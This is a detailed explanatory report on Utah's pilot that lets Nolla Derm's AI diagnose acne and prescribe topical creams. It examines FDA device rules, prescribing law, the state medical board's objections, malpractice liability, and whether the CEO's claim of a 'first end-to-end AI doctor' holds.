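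In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from this definition. The exemption was meant for programs that help a clinician decide, such as one that suggests drugs for a doctor to consider. To qualify, the software has to meet all four conditions in the table.

| Condition | Nolla Derm in stage one | Nolla Derm in later stages |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images | Fails | Fails |
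| It displays or analyses medical information | Meets it | Meets it |
| It gives recommendations to a health care professional | Probably meets it | Fails, because it issues the prescription itself |
| The professional can check the reasons for a recommendation and needn't rely on it | Unclear, because Nolla hasn't published what its reviewers see | Fails, because nobody checks beforehand |

The face scan alone disqualifies Nolla Derm from the exemption, because FDA guidance counts pictures taken for a medical purpose, including photographs of skin, as medical images. This is true even in stage one, when two doctors approve each prescription. If Nolla dropped the scan and relied on its questionnaire, the app would still lose the exemption in stage two, because Congress exempted software that advises professionals, not software that treats patients directly.

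The FDA exempts many low-risk devices from review before they go on sale, and it chooses not to enforce its rules against some simple health apps, such as those that match symptoms to possible conditions and advise people when to see a doctor. Nolla could argue that its app belongs in this group because acne creams are safe enough, but that argument seems weak because the software both makes the diagnosis and issues the prescription.

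Nolla doesn't appear to have FDA clearance for the app. The launch coverage mentions none, and Nolla publicised its state authorisation so widely that it would almost certainly have publicised a federal one too. In 2025 its founders said they would seek "FDA certifications" as their systems became more autonomous, and the systems have since become more autonomous. Nolla's contract with the Utah Department of Commerce makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits the pilot needs and requires it to show them to the Office on request.

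The usual reply is that prescribing is part of practising medicine, which the states regulate. *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah*, a news report on the earlier Doctronic pilot, contrasted this with the FDA's position that it has authority over devices that diagnose, treat or prevent disease. But the two powers normally operate side by side, as when states license radiologists and the FDA clears the scanners they use. According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), some medical experts already wanted the FDA to regulate Doctronic's software as a device. They would have a stronger case for regulating Nolla's software, because it analyses photographs and makes a diagnosis.

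Aaron and Robertson (2026) discussed the FDA's role in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, a short opinion article in the medical journal JAMA. They wrote it about Doctronic, nearly six months before Nolla's launch. Their abstract describes a system that prescribes "without physician involvement". That was premature in April, when a physician still approved every renewal, but it is a fair description of most prescriptions in the last stage of either pilot. They also point out that Doctronic's list of almost 200 drugs includes antidepressants, hormones and drugs against blood clots. If the FDA ranked the two products by potential harm, it would probably investigate Doctronic first, even though Nolla's app more clearly fits the definition of a device.

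The FDA may not want to act against either. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that favours light, uniform regulation of AI and tells federal agencies to look for state measures that obstruct it. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that the Doctronic pilot might suit that policy, particularly because it is limited in scope, loosens oversight in phases and sticks to routine, lower-risk prescribing. It also warns that the pilot could draw scrutiny if federal standards later diverge from Utah's. An executive order can't waive an act of Congress, so if Nolla Derm needs FDA clearance now, it will still need it if the agency later takes more interest.

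### May software prescribe?

Under the same federal act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only if a practitioner "licensed by law" has prescribed it. The states decide whom to license. Utah hasn't licensed Nolla's software, and every prescription is issued under a supervising physician's licence, so Utah can reply that the practitioner is human.

That works well for the first 100 patients, because two doctors have approved their prescriptions. In stage three, most prescriptions will carry the name of a doctor who has never looked at the case, and a court might not accept them as that doctor's own. The law does sometimes let doctors authorise treatment without assessing each patient, as with standing orders for vaccines. If a court ruled against Nolla, the pharmacies would also be at legal risk, because federal law treats a drug dispensed without a valid prescription as misbranded,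 which is an offence. A pharmacist can't tell from the prescription whether a doctor looked at the photographs.

In January 2025, David Schweikert, a Republican representative from Arizona, introduced a bill in Congress that would settle the question. The Healthy Technology Act would count an AI as a practitioner if the state had authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the software. Nolla could at best claim to meet only the state requirement.

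The bill has not become law. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and doesn't appear to have moved since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and a supporter would then have to reintroduce it. Legislators often write bills to remove a doubt, so this one doesn't prove that AI prescribing is illegal today. But a company that relies on the current law's wording depends on an interpretation that no court seems to have tested.

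### The medical board's letter

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing and disciplining doctors, objected to AI prescribing on medical grounds. The objection was part of a dispute about prescription renewals that began before Nolla's launch. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter urging the Office to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The signatories were eight physicians and three physician assistants. One physician and the board's two public members did not sign.

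In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also rejected the idea that renewals are routine, arguing that each one requires someone to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. A clinician quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer after the original prescription.

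The state refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), a letter from Boyd and from Mark Steinagel, who directs the Division of Professional Licensing. They argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was approving every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and added in a footnote that the board should have agreed on its own letter in a public meeting.

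Some of the board's objections apply to acne creams more than others.

| The board's objection | The state's answer | Does it apply to Nolla? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody consulted the board before the launch | Several medical professionals reviewed the pilot, and the board would have a larger part in future ones | Probably less, since the state and Nolla both say board members took part |
| A clinician must reassess the patient at each refill | The AI checks for side effects, interactions and allergies, and whether the drug still works | Partly. Acne creams rarely interact with other drugs, but a patient's condition or pregnancy status can change |
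| Patients may stay on poor treatment for months or years | Patients must see a physician, in person or remotely, at regular intervals | Partly. Weekly check-ins help, if patients answer them |
| Financial motives overrode patient safety | The state has no financial interest in any company | Yes. The state's answer leaves out the company's own interest |

The state also reassured the board that Doctronic's AI was "strictly prohibited" from changing a treatment plan or starting a new prescription. Less than six months later, Utah let Nolla's AI start new prescriptions. The state's letter had described only Doctronic's contract, so this didn't break a promise. But a board member who had accepted renewals because someone had already examined the patient and chosen the drug would not have that reassurance with Nolla.

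Alan Smith, chair of the Utah Medical Board, said in May that an AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it receives, and that patients leave things out, sometimes deliberately (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Nolla's acne questionnaire has the same weakness, and a new patient has no earlier prescription to show that a clinician once considered the case.

At the same meeting, the board voted unanimously to ratify the April letter and enter it into the record. Both public members were present, although neither had signed the letter. The vote addressed the state's complaint about procedure, so the letter is now the board's formal position on Doctronic.

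By then, the state had some results to offer in reply. Utah officials reported in their *Healthcare AI* slides, prepared for a discussion with the board, that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is more useful than an agreement rate alone because it accounts for ordinary differences of opinion among doctors. The slides also described the system as overcautious, and Boyd told the Inquirer that it often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors. These results partly answer the board's objections about renewals, but they provide little evidence about diagnosing new patients from photographs, which Doctronic's AI doesn't do.

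### Did the board help with Nolla's pilot?

According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla says it worked with the Utah Medical Board before the launch. Boyd told KSL, more cautiously, that board members were included in developing the pilot. A few members could have commented on the proposal without the board approving it.

The board's minutes support Boyd's version better than Nolla's. In May, two members, Craig Davis and Jonathan Olsen, said they wanted the Office to communicate with the board when reviewing and testing pilots. The board then voted to meet with the Office about how to regulate pilots. At that meeting, on 18 June, the Utah Medical Board spent much of the time discussing whether to form a working group, and a state official asked for the names of members interested in helping. Neither set of minutes mentions Nolla or acne.

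In its slides, the Office asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, and Nolla's may well have been one of them. The board had further meetings scheduled for 16 July and 17 September, so members had time to discuss the proposal before October. The board doesn't seem to have made any public statement for or against Nolla. Neither the April letter nor Nolla's account establishes the board's view of the acne pilot.

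James Sutton, one of the physician assistants who signed the letter, complained in June that the discussion had started with "how do we do this" when it should have started with "should we do this". Consultation of this kind doesn't resolve that complaint, because reviewers can improve the safety rules in a company's proposal, but by the time they receive it, the Office has usually moved on to the details.

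### What the profession has said about Nolla

Doctors' organisations have said much more about Doctronic than about Nolla. The only prominent reaction to the acne pilot seems to be from John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, and little of it is publicly available. *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors* (Responsibility2nd, 2026), an internet forum post, copies a news summary that paraphrases Whyte as arguing that such tools shouldn't practise medicine autonomously.

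This fits what Whyte had said about Doctronic. Whyte told Fortune (2026) in January that medicine is "about judgment, context, and accountability" and that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack proper physician oversight. Whyte was objecting to the lack of a doctor, whatever the drug, so Nolla's choice of mild creams wouldn't meet the objection. Stage one would come close to meeting it, so the dispute is over the later stages and whether checking a sample counts as proper oversight.

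Dermatologists have the most relevant expertise, but none of their associations appears to have commented publicly on Nolla. In a general position from 2019, the American Academy of Dermatology prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it wants software to support doctors, not replace them, so it would probably dislike stage three. Dermatologists, like the American Medical Association's members, also have a financial interest in who may treat acne, which is a reason to examine their arguments as well as their conclusions.

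Other organisations have taken positions on AI renewals that would presumably cover initial prescriptions too:

- The American College of Physicians, which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, asked Utah's board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.
- The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board's call for a suspension in May. In July it published a letter in which Public Citizen and ten other organisations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to push its members to oppose AI renewals until someone had reviewed their legality and safety.
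- Mark Staz of that federation told the Utah board in June that its guidance treats AI as a tool to assist a clinician, and that it has none for AI acting alone.
- Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association told the same meeting that AI should not replace care. McOmber suggested setting out what AI can do in medicine now and extending it slowly.

McOmber's proposal is close to Utah's programme, which starts with narrow tasks and adds to them. Mark Sendak, a physician who advised the board at the June meeting, said the state's test programme helps balance the competing concerns. Sendak also belongs to the state's healthcare AI advisory group, so his view was not entirely independent.

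Nolla has answered its critics with arguments about access and control. Wenus said AI will matter most when it "helps people get care they otherwise would not receive". Nolla says about one in three Americans live in a "health-care desert", where care is hard to reach. According to the forum post, an ordinary dermatology visit costs $150 to $300, compared with an introductory price of $4.99 a month for the app. An uninsured patient in a rural county may have no other realistic way to get a prescription, and critics who compare Nolla's AI with a careful dermatologist tend to overlook this patient. But Nolla's human clinicians could already reach the same patient by phone in 2025, so the argument depends on the AI making treatment much cheaper, and an introductory price isn't evidence of that.

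The list of drugs, the staged checks and the state's power to stop the pilot support Fadul's claim that people can control this AI. According to the forum post, the software must also hand a case to a doctor if it can't "confidently select a treatment", but this safeguard doesn't catch mistakes that the software makes with high confidence.

Fadul was less cautious with KSL, saying that the system had been thoroughly tested and that the pilot "is just a chance to do it live". That is hard to reconcile with the state's description of the pilot as a test of whether the AI is safe. Fadul also said the approach looked promising for radiology, urinary infections and influenza. Doctors usually treat urinary infections and influenza with oral drugs, and a missed urinary infection can spread to the kidneys. The company's best argument for starting with acne, that creams seldom do serious harm, would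 not apply to these uses.

### Who answers for a harmful prescription

Suppose Dana, the invented patient, has severe nodules that the software grades as moderate acne. She uses a cream for four months and ends up with scars. To win a malpractice claim against a doctor, she would have to show that the doctor owed her proper care, gave her worse care than a reasonable doctor would have, and caused the scars by doing so. How easily she could show this depends on when she joined the pilot.

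| Stage | Who makes the decision | Dana's claim against a physician | Dana's claim against Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The AI proposes and two physicians approve | An ordinary malpractice claim against both | For its physicians' mistakes, if it employs them, and for faulty software |
| Two | The AI | For missing the error at the weekly review | For issuing the wrong prescription |
| Three | The AI | For poor supervision, unless a physician reviewed her case | The main claim |

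In stage one, the doctors might argue that the nodules didn't show in the photographs. Dana's lawyer would reply that a reasonable doctor who couldn't judge how deep a lump was would have asked to see her in person.

Stage two would change less than it seems. A doctor should review Dana's case within about a week, and scars from undertreated acne develop over months, so a doctor who misses the nodules could still be responsible for most of the damage. The delay matters more for harm that comes quickly, such as a badly irritated face.

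In stage three, a doctor probably wouldn't see Dana's photographs unless she reported a problem. The supervising physician's name would be on her prescription, and she could argue that the physician was careless to let software prescribe under their licence and check one case in ten. The physician would reply that the state had approved that arrangement. A jury might be persuaded, which would leave the company as the main target.

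Courts have no settled way to judge the company. They could ask whether the software met the standard of a reasonable doctor, or they could treat it as a product and ask whether it was defective. Under the second approach, Dana might not have to prove that anyone was careless. American courts disagree on whether software counts as a product for this purpose. Sheppard Mullin concluded from the Doctronic pilot that the rules on AI liability and malpractice "are not yet fully settled", and suggested that Doctronic's malpractice cover for its AI might influence later decisions.

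Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm, which puts Dana in a better position than users of most apps. The contract also preserves patients' claims "except as related to the relief granted", so she could sue over bad treatment but probably couldn't argue that Nolla was at fault simply because its software had no medical licence. The lack of FDA clearance might help her more. If the app needed it, her lawyer could present its absence as evidence that the company had been careless.

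The state knows it hasn't resolved these questions. Its slides list liability and unlicensed practice among the subjects people had asked it to examine, and note that Doctronic's terms had changed to make liability clearer. William Hamilton, a physician on the medical board, raised liability and accountability again at the June meeting.

Most patients would never get to court. A week of burning skin or a few months of the wrong cream is worth little in damages, and a malpractice case needs expert witnesses who can cost more than the patient would win. A complaint to the Division of Professional Licensing is free, and in stage one it could lead the Division to investigate the doctors who approved the prescription. In stage three there may be no doctor's decision to investigate, and the Division has agreed to relax its own rules for the software. The Office could still end the pilot, but that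 would not compensate Dana.

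## Is Nolla the first end-to-end AI doctor?

On 5 October 2026, the day the pilot opened, Luis Wenus wrote on X: "This makes Nolla the first ever actual end-to-end AI doctor." The news site Digg reproduced the post. Wenus reasoned that Nolla was the first organisation in the United States, and possibly in the world, with regulatory approval for AI to issue initial prescriptions.

He draws a conclusion about what the product is from a regulator's permission for one act. A company can be the first to get a permission and still have a limited product. The first company with a permit to test a driverless car, for example, didn't have a car that could drive itself everywhere. Whether his conclusion follows depends on what "first", "approval", "end-to-end" and "doctor" mean.

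### Earlier AI prescribers and AI doctors

Two other companies' AI systems were already handling prescriptions in Utah, but only renewals. In Doctronic's pilot, patients confirm their identity through an outside service and photograph a pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks Surescripts, a national network for electronic prescriptions, for a newer prescription. If the dose has changed, a clinician takes over. Otherwise the AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician.

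Doctronic's proposal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attached to its agreement, rules out new prescriptions and changes to treatment. Under the proposal, physicians approve every renewal at first, then review the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they are issued, and finally check 5–10% each month. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

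If renewing a drug counts as prescribing it, Doctronic was nine months ahead of Nolla. Aaron and Robertson had already called Doctronic's software the first AI drug prescriber in the title of their article.

Doctronic's proposal also suggests why renewals came first. It cites *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study that Doctronic's two founders co-wrote. Across 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99% of the time, but its leading diagnosis matched only 81% of the time. Expert reviewers preferred the AI's performance in just over a third of the mismatches, so many of these weren't its mistakes. Still, the AI and clinicians disagreed far more often about the diagnosis, which is already established for a renewal but which Nolla's AI has to make.

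Legion Health's AI is more limited. It renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, for patients who already take them. It can't start a drug or change a dose, and it may not renew benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI must pass a patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for one. A physician approves the first 250 requests in advance and reviews the next 1,000 afterwards.

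A clinic in Saudi Arabia came closer to what Nolla does, because its AI handles new patients. The Shanghai startup Synyi AI opened it in April 2025 with the local Almoosa Health Group, according to Gulf News' *Inside Saudi Arabia's AI doctor clinic*. Patients describe symptoms on a tablet to the AI, "Dr. Hua", which asks follow-up questions and analyses X-rays and heart tracings that human assistants take. It then produces a diagnosis and treatment plan.

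According to OODAloop's *Chinese startup trials first AI doctor clinic in Saudi Arabia*, a human doctor reviews and signs each plan without seeing the patient, and emergencies that the AI can't handle also go to a doctor. Zhang Shaodian, Synyi AI's chief executive, nevertheless said the company was taking the final step "to let AI diagnose and treat the patients directly". Synyi AI also reported an error rate below 0.3% in earlier testing, which is hard to interpret without knowing how it defined an error.

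The clinic began with about 30 respiratory conditions, including asthma and sore throats. The Decoder's *A Tencent-backed startup has brought an AI doctor to the clinic* reported that Synyi AI planned to expand to about 50 conditions, including some skin diseases, and was using the pilot to gather data for regulatory approval.

| System | What the AI decides | What a human must approve |
|---|---|---|
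| Doctronic, Utah | Whether to renew one of nearly 200 drugs | Every renewal in the first phase, none in advance after that unless someone refers the case |
| Legion Health, Utah | Whether to renew a psychiatric drug | The first 250 requests, none in advance after that unless the AI or patient refers the case |
| Synyi AI, Saudi Arabia | The diagnosis and treatment plan for about 30 conditions | Every treatment plan |
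| Nolla Derm, Utah | The diagnosis, severity and topical treatment of acne | Every prescription for the first 100 patients, none in advance after that unless someone refers the case |

In stage one, Nolla's AI has no more independence than Dr. Hua had. In both cases, software proposes a treatment for a new patient, and a doctor who hasn't met the patient has to approve it. Nolla needs two doctors to agree, and its AI treats one disease, while Dr. Hua treated about 30. Nolla's permission to drop the advance approval after 100 patients is new.

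Companies that automate nearly everything else have tended to leave the final decision to a doctor. FutureClinic, a startup that sells software for online clinics, advertises healthcare that is "99% AI, 1% doctor". Its AI interviews patients by voice and suggests treatments, and a doctor reads a summary in under a minute before deciding. Nolla would remove this review, which is brief but gives a doctor the chance to stop a bad prescription.

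In the United States, Wenus's premise is probably right if "approval" means permission for a pilot. Utah's agreements with Doctronic and Legion both exclude new prescriptions. Doctronic's founders told Fortune in January that they hoped to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases if their system proved safe, so Nolla reached this point before a better-known competitor with the same plan.

The claim that Nolla was first in the world is much harder to establish. Someone would have to check country by country, and systems that no regulator had authorised would be the hardest to find. In 2022, China's National Health Commission banned online clinics from using AI to generate prescriptions automatically, which suggests that some were doing so or might soon have started. An unauthorised system would contradict "first ever" but not Wenus's premise, which concerns approval.

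### What Utah approved

In its agreement with Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce expressly declines to endorse or approve the company's use of AI. The term "regulatory approval" is therefore wrong if it refers to the product.

The word "approved" is easier to defend if it refers to the pilot, since officials use it that way. On its page about the earlier renewals pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that the Office "has approved a new pilot program with Doctronic".

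But in medicine, most people would take "regulatory approval" to mean that an agency had examined the evidence and found the product safe and effective. The FDA did something close to this in 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a doctor interpreting them. Its maker had first tested it in a trial of 900 patients. Utah, by contrast, let Nolla begin so that the state could collect evidence.

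Martin Varsavsky, the founder of a startup called Certuma, plans to build the first AI doctor approved by the FDA, according to Forbes' *This Serial Entrepreneur Wants The FDA To Approve His AI Doctor* (2026). If he succeeds, Certuma will have a better claim than Nolla to be the first approved AI doctor.

Nolla's contract gave Wenus more freedom to publicise the pilot than Doctronic had under its original terms, which required the Office's written permission to mention the agreement in advertising, media or promotional material. Nolla's contract does forbid implying an endorsement, and "regulatory approval" comes close to that, but the Office would have little reason to object because the state uses the word "approval" for its own pilots.

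The company was more careful in its announcement than its chief executive was in the post. It claimed only that a state regulator had authorised the pilot, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

### Which steps the AI performs

"End-to-end" can mean that one company provides every step of care or that an AI performs every step. Nolla and its investor General Catalyst already used the idea in the first sense in 2025. General Catalyst described the service as an "end-to-end health assurance journey", and Nolla Health promised diagnosis, treatment, prescriptions and follow-up "in one seamless experience", overseen by clinicians.

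Many telehealth companies offer that. Doctronic lets people discuss a skin problem with its chatbot and then pay $39 for a video visit with a human doctor who can prescribe. If Wenus meant that the company as a whole is end-to-end, the Utah pilot made no difference to his claim. His post describes something new only if the AI performs the steps, and whether it does depends on the stage.

| Step | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three |
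|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a medical history and taking photographs | Patient, through the app | The same | The same |
| Diagnosing acne and grading it | AI, before two physicians review the case | AI | AI |
| Choosing a treatment from the fixed list | AI, before two physicians review the case | AI | AI |
| Deciding to issue the prescription | Two physicians | AI | AI |
| Acting as prescriber of record | Supervising physician | The same | The same |
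| Dispensing the medicine | Pharmacist | The same | The same |
| Reviewing the decision after issue | Not required, because physicians have already approved it | A physician, for every case | A physician, for a 10% sample and any case with an escalation or side effect |
| Weekly check-ins | Patient and probably the app | The same | The same |
| Answering medical questions | Physician | The same | The same |
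| Renewing a topical treatment | AI, with physicians' approval | AI | AI |
| Treating severe acne, treating pregnant patients or prescribing oral drugs | Human clinician | The same | The same |

When Wenus posted, two physicians had to approve every prescription, so the AI was not yet end-to-end in this sense.

From stage two, the AI can take an ordinary patient from the questionnaire to a prescription without a clinician making any decision. If Dana, the invented patient, has moderate acne and her cream works, she might never speak to a doctor. This is a real change from the Saudi clinic and from Nolla's own service in 2025.

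The description fits less well for patients whose cream fails. Even with the standard combination of creams, most patients don't have clear or almost clear skin after 12 weeks. The AI may be able to try another cream, but KSL reported that patients who don't get the results they want move up to a clinician. A human then handles the rest of their treatment.

Engineers also use "end-to-end" for a single model that learns to go from raw data to a final decision without hand-written rules in between. Some companies use the term this way for driverless cars, so some of Wenus's readers on X may have understood it in that sense. Nolla Derm almost certainly isn't end-to-end in this sense, because Utah requires fixed rules that can stop the software, and such rules are an advantage in a medical product.

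### Whether the app is a doctor

Nolla Derm can treat one disease, in adults with mild or moderate cases, using a short list of creams and gels. A physician's licence covers nearly the whole of medicine. To get one, a doctor has to finish medical school, pass national exams and train under supervision, usually in a hospital. Most doctors then specialise, but they can still legally treat conditions outside their specialty, as when a dermatologist treats asthma.

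Doctronic's AI is closer to a family doctor in the range of drugs it covers, from asthma inhalers to birth control pills. But it can only continue treatment that someone else has started.

The nearest human equivalent to Nolla Derm may be a pharmacist who supplies birth control under a state protocol, as Utah and many other states allow. The patient fills in a questionnaire, the pharmacist turns away anyone for whom the drugs would be risky, and everyone else chooses from a fixed range. This gets medicine to people who might otherwise go without, but nobody would call the pharmacist the patient's doctor.

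Doctors also have duties beyond the problem a patient came in with. If a dermatologist looking at Dana's acne noticed an irregular dark mole on her cheek, they would tell her to have it examined. Nolla Derm photographs the same cheek. The company has run a skin cancer app in Norway, but Utah authorised Nolla Derm to diagnose and treat acne, and Nolla hasn't announced whether the app would flag the mole. A patient who believes she has seen a doctor may assume she would have been told if the mole needed examining.

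Speaking about the renewals pilot, Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that Utah had in effect started "giving something that is not human a medical license", a remark Sunil quoted again when Nolla launched. He and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. Nolla's test for prescribing without advance approval is far narrower: a good record with about 100 acne patients. That might be a reasonable test for software that prescribes acne creams, but it would be a very poor test for a doctor.

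Nolla does seem to want a broader product. Nolla Health's trial listing, *Evaluation of One-Shot Vision Differential Diagnosis*, seeks 30 licensed clinicians for a study of AI medical interviewing. Eligible specialties include gynaecology, orthopaedics, paediatrics, psychiatry and emergency medicine. A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and making one is much closer to a doctor's general work than choosing an acne cream. The study also tests whether the AI's interviews are "non-inferior" to a standard, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. The study was still recruiting, so the listing is evidence of the company's ambition but not of what its AI can do.

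If "AI doctor" is only a marketing term, Nolla wasn't the first to use it. Doctronic calls itself "The world's #1 AI Doctor" and states on the same page that it is "not a licensed doctor" and "does not practice medicine". The last statement is hard to reconcile with its Utah pilot, since Doctronic would hardly have needed relief from state licensing rules if renewing prescriptions weren't part of practicing medicine. Still, Doctronic tells users plainly that its AI doctor is not a licensed doctor. Wenus's sentence doesn't make that distinction, and the word "actual" makes it harder to see.

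### Which versions of the claim hold

Wenus's claim is most convincing if it means that Nolla was the first company to get a US state's permission for an AI to diagnose a new patient, choose a medicine and issue the prescription without a doctor's advance approval. Although the permission covers only one disease and takes effect only after the first 100 patients, no system described above had it before.

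Other readings of the post are weaker.

| Reading | Does it hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI that any US state allowed to handle prescriptions | No | Doctronic's renewals came first |
| The first in the world to issue initial prescriptions with a regulator's permission | Unproven | Another country may have allowed it earlier |
| The first AI already prescribing to new patients on its own when Wenus posted | No | Two physicians still had to approve each prescription |
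| The first AI to provide all the care an acne patient might need | No | Humans treat severe cases and prescribe oral drugs |
| The first product that a company called an AI doctor | No | Doctronic and Synyi AI had both used the idea |
| The first AI that can replace a physician | No | It treats one condition and holds no licence |

The claim fails on the readings that a patient is most likely to take from the post. Someone who sees "actual end-to-end AI doctor" will probably not realize that it refers to an AI with a renewable one-year permission to choose between acne creams.

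### How news outlets reported it

News outlets mostly reported the narrower claim about initial prescriptions. None of the headlines below repeats "end-to-end AI doctor", though *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) comes close in its description of the state's pilots. That article grouped Nolla with Doctronic and Legion, whose systems only renew prescriptions.

News outlets repeated the word "approval" more readily. Bruce reported on launch day that Utah "approves" the pilot, and added in the summary that physicians would oversee it. *'AI-Powered Prescriptions' Pilot Program Announced By Medical Company* (2026), from the Florida station NewsRadio WIOD, called it the "first state-approved U.S. pilot". Like Utah's officials, both applied the word to the pilot rather than the app, but a reader could easily miss the difference. ABC News was more careful with the claim to be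 first, which it attributed to the company.

Headlines also understated doctors' role. The full headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) promised prescriptions "without direct human oversight". Sunil's headline used the phrase "without a doctor", though the article explained that automation would be phased in and that doctors would stay involved for the first 100 prescriptions. Both headlines described only the third stage and omitted the two before it.

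Some outlets instead understated the AI's role. Stevens described Utah as testing whether technology could widen access "without replacing human medical judgement", but from stage two the AI's judgement replaces a doctor's when it prescribes. *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), from the Texas radio station WBAP, sensibly narrowed the claim to the first "state-regulated path" for initial acne prescriptions. It also states that doctors must still review every case, which is true only until stage three.
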